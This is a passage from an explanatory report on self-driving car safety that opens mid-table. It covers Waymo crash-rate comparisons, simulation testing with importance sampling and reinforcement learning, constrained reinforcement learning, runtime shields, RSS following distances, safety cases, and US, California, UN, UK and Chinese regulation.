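| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
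| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of the remaining crashes are rear-end crashes. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, and better driving by Waymo can only partly prevent such crashes.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made the same comparison using a different method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even very minor robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report such crashes. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 per cent of them to the police.

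That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference.

The results for individual cities are less stable. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, which Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, a figure based on two crashes.

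### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars drive on easier roads than human drivers do. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Leaving out freeways and weighting by neighbourhood removes part of this difference. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The lack of this adjustment may make Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41 per cent of its crashes were in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cities also have little snow.

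Waymo writes its own crash reports and supplies the mileage. But the law requires the reports, NHTSA can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. IIHS judged each crash itself, though it still had to rely on Waymo's mileage. The wording of the reports can also influence a reader. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to extract facts from them. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model recognised this in only 7.

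**Many of the cars are empty**, so they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang found that, in more severe crashes across all companies, somebody was hurt in 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers and 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had passengers, somebody was hurt in 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. They do not explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board.

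**The average driver is a low standard.** The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than these drivers does not make a car "safe", and say it is fair to compare cars both with how people drive and with how well they could drive. Comparing cars with only sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles those drivers cover, which nobody records. Insurance claims are a partial substitute. In a study that Waymo cites, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in recent car models.

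**Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes**, so it does not publish one separately. In the IIHS figures, human drivers on comparable roads were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, equivalent to about six over Waymo's 271.3 million. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the difference would fall just short of significance at the 95 per cent confidence level. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but a rare fatal fault could still be missing from the record.

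Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the 82 per cent figure does not cover freeways, where its closed-lane failures happened. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not lead to a crash, such as the failures with school buses that led to a recall. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars have also got in the way of emergency vehicles.

None of these objections is nearly enough to account for the reduction in injury crashes on city streets. They matter much more for claims about deaths, freeways or a new version of the software.

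### Other operators, and Tesla

No American robotaxi company other than Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. IIHS judged that 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were serious enough for a police report. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that without mileage it is impossible to know how common such crashes are.

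Jang compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was between a fifth and a little over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers do both equally often. The ratio was similar without Waymo, at 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45. This method doesn't measure how often cars crash, so a company whose cars crashed ten times as often in every category would get the same result.

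The federal reports are also easy to misread. Waymo lists a driverless car's operator as "none", while Cruise always listed a remote operator, so a search for "none" in the data for 2021 to 2024 finds 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a poor measure of severity, because companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock to a sensor. Trucks towed only the automated car in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, although the automated car was usually the one that had been standing still. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times too common among driverless cars, but none remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

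Tesla's safety is even harder to assess. Most federal crash reports about Level 2 systems involve its cars, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The human in these cars is legally the driver and often prevents crashes, so figures such as Tesla's published miles per collision measure the person and the software together. The same is true of robotaxi rides with a safety monitor on board, which is how Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025.

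Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless miles listed separately. They also consider their own method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow.

### Making crashes common without changing the answer

In simulation, testers can shorten the wait by making other road users behave dangerously more often than they do in life. The raw crash rate is then far too high, but a technique called importance sampling corrects it. Each simulated encounter x gets a weight, its probability p(x) in real traffic divided by its probability q(x) in the test. The estimated crash rate over n encounters is

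(1/n) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the encounters that ended in a crash

In an invented example, the car ahead brakes very hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. The crash rate is therefore 1 per 100,000 encounters. Estimating that rate to within roughly 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million encounters.

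Now let the car ahead brake hard in half of all encounters. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 encounters there are about 1,000 hard stops and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001

This is the true rate, obtained with one five-thousandth of the simulation. The correction works only if the test includes everything that can cause a crash. If the car also sometimes hits cyclists and the test contains no cyclists, weighting the results cannot account for those crashes.

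A real encounter lasts for many steps, and its weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the test changes behaviour slightly at each of 200 steps, giving each step a weight of 0.95 or 1.05, the product can be anything from 0.00004 to 17,000. A single crash with an enormous weight can then dominate the estimate. The test therefore has to change behaviour only at the few moments when it matters.

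### Dense reinforcement learning

Finding those moments is a task for reinforcement learning. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, trained the vehicles around a tested car to choose when to be dangerous:

1. A model built from recordings of human drivers gives the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation. The background vehicles normally follow it.
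2. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that a background vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the tested car.
3. The simulator records the probability of the chosen manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, divided by its probability in the test.
4. If the cars crash, the product of these ratios becomes the weight of the crash.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because hardly anything the background vehicles do leads to a crash. The few informative steps are vastly outnumbered by the millions in which a car follows its lane. Feng and colleagues removed the states that were not critical to safety and joined up the rest, so the network trained on an unbroken series of dangerous moments, which is what "dense" refers to. Gigaflow discards uneventful steps for a similar reason, but it identifies them by their advantage.

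The team tested a real car running open-source driving software on two test tracks, one laid out as a motorway and one as city streets, while feeding it simulated traffic. The method estimated the car's crash rate between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. A test that would take 275 million miles in ordinary traffic would therefore take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

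The weights in this method also give an estimate of how often crashes would happen, whereas the adversaries trained against KataGo showed only that it could lose. The estimate is unbiased for the traffic in the model, but real traffic may differ. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the method will report about half the true rate of crashes caused by cutting in, however many tests the team runs. The method will also never try a hostile manoeuvre in a state that the filter wrongly treats as harmless.

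### When the simulated driver is at fault

A simulated road user that drives badly can also crash into the car being tested. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, report that the leading traffic models of 2024, which imitate recordings of human drivers, collided about 4 per cent of the time and left the road another 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The recorded drivers almost never did either. Engineers therefore have to work out whether each crash reveals a fault in the car or in the simulation.

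Suppose the tested car causes a crash in 1 of every 1,000 scenes, and a simulated driver hits it by mistake in 4 per cent of scenes. In 1,000 scenes, engineers would see 41 crashes, 40 of them caused by the simulated driver. The same problem affected Gigaflow's results on Waymax, where the rule-based cars caused more than half of the collisions.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their simulated drivers by self-play instead, on 10,000 recorded scenes, with a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Training took a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes, their collision rate was 0.44 per cent. In the example above, that would cut the false crashes from 40 to about 4, so roughly one crash in five would be real.

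These simulated drivers are good enough for finding a self-driving car's faults but not for measuring its crash rate. They crash about once every 10 km by the team's estimate, while Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 2.4 million km (1.5 million miles). Simulated drivers can also be too skilful. If they dodge every mistake the tested car makes, the test will show no failure even where a human driver would have been hit. Training them with a little human driving data, as the same team did in 2026, should make them behave more like real drivers, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them reliable enough to predict a crash rate on the road.

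Waymo has also tested its software by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replacing one of the drivers with its simulated car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This kind of test doesn't require guessing how often the situations arise. But it covers only the mistakes that people make, and a robotaxi can make others. Waymo itself argues that simulation can hide new situations that only driving without a human reveals.

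## Safety rules, runtime checks and safety cases

Crash counts and simulated tests help estimate how often a self-driving car fails, but they don't prevent failures. The three main ways to limit a learned driver are to cap the expected harm during training, check every action before the car carries it out, and set minimum distances that the car must keep. The developer then has to argue that the whole system is safe enough. In Europe, an official has to accept that argument before the car goes on sale, but in the United States no federal official has to read it.

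### A cap on expected cost

Knox and colleagues found that designers set crash penalties by trial and error and usually far too low. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the guessed penalty with a limit. The designer defines a cost separately from the reward, such as 1 for each collision, and chooses the highest acceptable expected total, d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost, training should

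maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for cars, names the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to do this. It merges the two aims into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ works as a penalty per unit of cost, and training finds its value. The policy changes to raise L, and after each round λ changes too:

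λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. λ rises when the policy collides too often, which increases the penalty for collisions, and falls when the policy stays well under the limit.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two policies and a cost limit of 8. The table adds names for them and the value of L at two settings of λ:

| Policy | Return | Cost | L at λ = 2 | L at λ = 4 |
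|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 12 | 82 | 74 |
| Careful | 70 | 5 | 76 | 82 |

Only the careful policy keeps the cost within the limit of 8. At λ = 2 the fast policy scores higher, so training moves towards it, the cost goes over 8 and λ rises. At λ = 4 the careful policy scores higher, so the cost drops below 8 and λ falls. The two policies score the same at about λ = 2.86, and training can keep switching between them as λ moves above and below that value, breaking the limit each time it returns to the fast policy.

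A cap on an average does not rule out any single crash. With the same numbers, a car that used the fast policy on three trips in seven and the careful one on the other four would have an average cost of exactly 8. Its average return would be 78.6, which is higher than that of the careful policy alone. The best way to meet the cap therefore has a cost above 8 on three trips in seven. A limit of one crash per 10,000 trips similarly allows 100 crashes in a million trips, and all of them could happen at the same junction.

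*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method called Feasible Actor Critic, which replaces the single λ with a multiplier λ(s) that depends on the state. Thousands of quiet miles therefore can't offset one dangerous turn at the junction. But the method still limits an expected cost, which a network has to estimate.

Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Any car that moves has some chance of a collision, so λ would keep rising until the car stayed parked. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of zero collisions for a group of simulated agents, but it caps λ. Once λ reaches the cap, the constraint is a fixed penalty again.

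Policies trained with a safety constraint often still violate it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates of about 90 and 47 per cent for a Lagrangian version of PPO on two tasks with a simulated car. The paper proposes a different rule for adjusting λ, so Lagrangian methods can do better than these figures.

A realistic limit for road driving would be harder still, because λ is adjusted only from costs recorded during training. With a limit of one crash per million kilometres, the policy would have to drive many millions of kilometres between adjustments. Gigaflow could simulate that distance, but λ would then depend on the simulated crash rate, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

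### A shield, step by step

A shield is a program that checks the actions a policy proposes and replaces any that, according to a model, could lead to harm. Unlike a cap, it checks every action while the car is driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry 41 metres ahead. The policy picks an acceleration every half second. In the shield's model, the lorry stays still and the car can brake at 6 m/s².

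1. The policy proposes to keep its speed.
2. The shield predicts the next half second. The car would travel 10 metres, leaving 31.
3. It works out whether full braking from there would still stop the car in time. That takes 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres, so the shield rejects the action.
4. It looks for the mildest change that passes. Braking at 1 m/s² would leave 31.1 metres when the car needs 31.7. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave 31.3 metres when it needs 30.1, so the shield substitutes that.
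5. Half a second later it repeats the check, and now only full braking passes.

The shield allows only actions after which the car can still avoid the lorry by braking fully. If the model is right, the car therefore never hits the lorry, whatever the policy proposes.

On a wet road, however, the brakes might manage only 5 m/s². Full braking at the start would have stopped the car in 40 metres, just in time. The shield instead allows half a second of gentle braking before full braking, and the car hits the lorry at 7 m/s (25 km/h). The check's logic was correct, but one number in its model, the braking rate, was too high. A designer could always assume weak braking, but the car would then slow early for every obstacle, even on dry roads. The shield also cannot respond to a lorry that the cameras never detect.

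Some shields restrain the car more smoothly, with a safety margin h that is positive while the car is safe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state)

where η now sets how fast the margin may shrink. With h = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the next value must be at least 0.4, and the one after that at least 0.32. The car can approach the limit, but more and more slowly.

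In traffic, engineers may not have a formula for what each action does, so some methods learn one. The safety layer in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* picks the action a that is closest to the policy's proposal and satisfies

g × a + c ≤ d

where c is the present cost and g is a network's estimate of how much the action changes it. Say the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², with c = 0.3, g = 0.2 and d = 0.1 (invented values). The condition then requires a ≤ −1, so the car brakes at 1 m/s². If the true g is 0.1, the cost after braking is 0.2, twice the limit, and the layer can't detect this because it has only its own estimate to go by.

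A shield also complicates training. Suppose the policy proposes driving on towards a lorry, but the shield brakes and nothing bad happens. If the training program credits the proposal with that result, the policy learns that driving on is safe. The program has to record the action the car actually took, a point *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers in an exercise. Even then, a policy that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger without one.

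Waymo's onboard validation layer is a runtime check of this general kind.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of fixed rules for such checks in 2017. They named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

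d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is 0.

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most it might accelerate before it responds.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car commits to.
- b_max is the hardest that the front car might brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since that car also moves forward while braking.

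In this example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². These values are plausible but not official.

d_min = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

That is a gap of 3.4 seconds, when drivers often learn to leave two. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
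| Response time of 0.5 seconds | 79 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 84 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Front car stops dead, for instance against a wall | 159 m |

A designer who wants shorter gaps may choose 39 metres. If a slippery road or a full load then limits the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², the rear car hits the front car at a relative speed of 19 m/s (69 km/h).

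The cautious values also reduce road capacity. With gaps of 103 metres and cars 5 metres long, one lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with about 1,660 with two-second gaps. Other drivers will also move into a gap that size. RSS then requires the rear car, after its response time, to brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. In dense traffic, the car could have to brake firmly every few minutes in response to ordinary lane changes.

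RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way, blocked views and avoiding crashes that others cause. Its inventors proved that there would be no collisions if every road user obeyed all the rules and the assumptions about braking and response held. Real road users don't obey them all, so in practice the promise is only that a car following the rules will not be to blame for a crash.

Blame is a useful idea because no car can avoid every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot avoid a lorry that swerves into it. But a blameless car can still be dangerous. Suppose a regulator sets b_max at 8 m/s² and a sports car in front brakes at 10 m/s². The car behind may hit it after following every rule, and under the RSS definition it would not be to blame. That definition is not the law, and a court could assign fault differently. The choice of values such as b_max also determines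 how many crashes count as nobody's fault. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that a model like RSS should state, but does not set their values.

### What the limits cost, and where they clash

Limits tend to make a car slower, as the safety penalties did in Waymo's 2022 study. They can also make a car more dangerous if they conflict with each other. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that learned from an expert driver under a cap on acceleration and braking, which makes sense for comfort. The trained policy stayed within the cap but hit pedestrians more often than the expert had, because it could not brake hard enough. The paper's remedy is to rank the constraints so that braking for a visible pedestrian takes precedence over the cap.

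Most runtime checks stop the car as a last resort, but this causes problems when a whole fleet does it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The account does not show that a runtime check caused the stops, but a check that halts the car whenever it cannot confirm that continuing is safe would have the same effect.

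All three kinds of limit cover only what someone thought to write down, so none would keep a car out of a lane that is closed but empty unless an engineer had added a rule for it.

### A safety case for a learned planner

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used such arguments for decades. For a planner trained partly by reinforcement learning, the top of one might look like this:

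- **Claim:** With software version N, the robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on city streets within its operational design domain.
- **Argument:** The planner drives safely in the situations it will meet there, a runtime check stops most of its remaining errors, and the company would notice and correct any rise in risk.
- **Evidence:** Test results, road data and records of how engineers built the system, each attached to a narrower claim.

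The narrower claims carry the weight:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ranks safe driving above unsafe driving | Returns for pairs of good and bad drives, and the crash rate at which driving stops paying | Covers only the pairs that someone thought of |
| Training covered the operational design domain | Counts of each type of scene, and searches for failures | Layouts that nobody listed |
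| The simulator predicts behaviour on the road | The same drives in reality and in simulation | Very few real near misses to compare |
| The runtime check stops dangerous plans | Deliberately inserted faults, and a record of blocked plans | May share its perception with the planner |
| Version N is at least as safe as the last one | The same tests on both, and a gradual release | Rare harm may not show before the next version replaces it |

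Nearly every published reward fails some of Knox and colleagues' checks. These flaws may matter less than they seem to, because an assessor can judge a policy by how it drives, and CaRL drives well despite its reward. The assessor can still use the flaws to decide which behaviour to examine, because training will have pushed the policy towards whatever is rewarded too highly, such as progress past a line of cones.

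A claim that training covered enough situations is harder to defend. A developer can show that the policy practised on 10,000 road closures, but not that the next road crew will place its cones in a way that resembles those examples. The Go program KataGo played tens of millions of games in training without learning to defend groups of its stones that formed a ring.

Simulator validity is probably the weakest point, because other claims depend on it. The searches for failures, most tests of the runtime check and the comparison between versions all run in the simulator. If simulated drivers brake for the robotaxi more readily than real ones do, all of that evidence is too favourable. The doubts about the five claims are therefore not independent, so an assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each claim cannot multiply the figures to get 77 per cent confidence in all five.

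Safety evidence for one version of the driving software may not apply after an update. An engineer who changes one line of ordinary code can often show which functions it affects, but retraining a network changes millions of parameters together, so a fix for closed lanes could alter how the car behaves at roundabouts. Rerunning the old tests will catch this only if one of them covers roundabouts, and the new version's driving record builds up too slowly to show whether it is still safe.

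### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Three technical standards describe what should go into a safety case. They are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding, and none sets a maximum crash rate.

**UL 4600**, from the American standards body UL, requires a safety case. It lists many topics the case must cover, including machine learning, simulation, maintenance and misuse of the car, and it requires an assessor who is independent of the developers. The company must also attach measurable indicators to its claims and track them after launch. If it claims that its cars enter closed lanes less than once in ten million miles, a few entries in one week disprove the claim even if nobody is hurt. This makes UL 4600 the best answer so far to the problem of updates, provided the company chooses indicators that can reveal its failures.

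**ISO 21448**, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise when no component has failed. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the network mistakes a white lorry for sky. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk from the known ones, and gather evidence that few unknown ones remain. That last step is difficult even with the standard. For closures, developers have to identify which signs, lighting conditions and gaps between cones mislead the car.

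**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to set safety requirements for the trained model, check whether their data are complete and representative, analyse how the model can fail, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor the model in use. The data requirements suit imitation learning, because an assessor can inspect a fixed set of recordings. A policy trained by self-play produces its own data, so an assessor would have to inspect the simulator, the other road users in it and the reward instead.

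### The United States: recalls first, standards later

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, and a car that meets them needs no federal permission for its driving software. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026. By law, such standards must be objective and use tests that a manufacturer can repeat. It is easier to write such a test for braking distance than for whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA is helping to set up a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first standards, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

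Until then, the agency acts mostly after something has gone wrong. Between June and December 2025 it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026 its follow-up under the current reporting order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

Cars without a steering wheel or pedals need permission because they don't meet standards written for human drivers. NHTSA has allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 such robotaxis a year for two years. The agency attaches operating conditions to these exemptions and can change those conditions as the software develops. This is the closest the federal government comes to approving a driving system. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) gives UL 4600 as one example of a process that applicants can document when seeking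 an exemption for a new safety feature, but does not require it.

A stricter plan seems to have stalled. In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary programme in which outside assessors would examine a company's safety case. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2025) reasonably asked who would count as independent, what evidence would be enough and how the programme would fit with self-certification. NHTSA's summary of its work in July 2026 does not mention the programme. Several bills for a federal framework were before Congress in June 2026 (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

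### California's rules of April 2026

States decide which self-driving cars may use their roads, and California has the most detailed permit system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finished a major revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. The state Assembly's overview describes the main changes.

Companies must now complete a set number of test miles before they can get each permit. For ordinary cars, a company needs 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can apply to run them without one. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a test driver, then another 500,000 without one before commercial use. These requirements screen out immature systems but don't show that a system is safe. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities, and the test driver would have prevented some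 crashes.

The DMV can now also cut a fleet's size, hours or operational design domain, as with the freeway ban on Waymo in November, or require a person in the car. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

The new reports are more useful than the old ones. Companies used to count "disengagements", the times when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off, but the count depended on how nervous the driver was. They now have to report total mileage, system failures and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to move it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, and the type of object that seems to have triggered it. Repeated hard braking for shadows, for example, would reveal a fault in perception before it led to a rear-end crash.

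Police can cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. But the company forwards the notice to the DMV, the police need not send a copy, and the rules specify no penalty. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Philip Koopman points out that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what happens with the information is what matters. The rules for emergencies have firmer deadlines. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

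The overview mentions no requirement to disclose training data, simulators or rewards. The evidence California collects is about what the car does on the road.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted a UN Regulation and a matching Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems. The two differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

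UN Regulation 185, the binding text of the new global rules for driverless vehicles, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections on 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties object. The forecast in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules would enter into force in about a month was therefore too early for this regulation.

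Both texts require a safety case showing that the manufacturer's system is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human, a higher bar than the average driver in most crash statistics. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, test tools proven to be credible, recorders in the cars and a monitoring programme after launch. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies on this kind of assurance instead of stated performance figures. Two authorities could therefore read the same case and disagree about whether the system drives carefully enough. Guidance meant to make their judgements consistent was still a draft in the summer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

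A national approval authority or a technical service, usually a testing company that the authority has designated, checks the evidence. The European Union (2026) already uses this arrangement under its own rules for fully automated vehicles. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. It also assesses whether the simulations are suitable, so the UN rules address simulator validity more directly than any American rule.

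The rules are vaguer about training. A proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, concedes that authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI features. The rules on updates are clearer. Another document on the same site, which lists reinforcement learning among the methods in use, states that regulated systems do not learn on the road. Each retraining produces a new version that the company must validate and have assessed again before sending it to cars. It is not yet clear how much of the safety case an authority will re-examine for a monthly update.

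### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's main law on self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, requires them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives, and makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold it. The government will authorise each type of car, and inspectors will investigate incidents without aiming to assign blame. The Act can't be fully used yet. Much of the detail still depended on secondary legislation in July 2026, as Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation*. Until ministers write that legislation, nobody can know what evidence about training a company will have to provide. The penalty for withholding information could matter here, because a developer that knew of a serious flaw in its simulator would take a legal risk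 by leaving it out of its safety information.

China has so far allowed automated cars on its roads through pilot schemes. National ministries approve particular models for particular roads, and city governments license robotaxi services. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first Level 3 cars, two models restricted to certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing. China voted for the UN texts in June. Its delegate had told a UN working party in January that the corresponding national rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Those provisions could include fixed tests, which regulators can apply more consistently than they can judge a safety case, though developers can also train for them more easily.

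| | Approval before driverless use | Who checks the evidence | Training and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | None for cars that meet ordinary standards | NHTSA, mostly after crashes or complaints | No requirement |
| California | Permits, after a minimum of test miles | The DMV | No known requirement |
| UN Regulation 185, from 2027 at the earliest | Type approval based on a safety case | Approval authority or technical service | Development process and simulators, with no specific rule on rewards |
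| United Kingdom | Authorisation under the 2024 Act, once the detailed rules exist | Government | Not yet settled |
| China | Approval of models in pilots, and city licences | Ministries and cities | National rule builds on the UN text |

None of these regimes is known to require a company to disclose its reward function. One reasonable argument against requiring it is that regulators don't ask human drivers what motivates them, and a rule about rewards would soon be out of date, or would push companies towards designs that are easy to explain but drive worse. But an assessor who knew the reward function could calculate in a few minutes the crash rate it tolerates, and could see whether it penalized entering a closed lane. Under the UN rules, an authority that audits a manufacturer's development process could presumably ask for the reward function.
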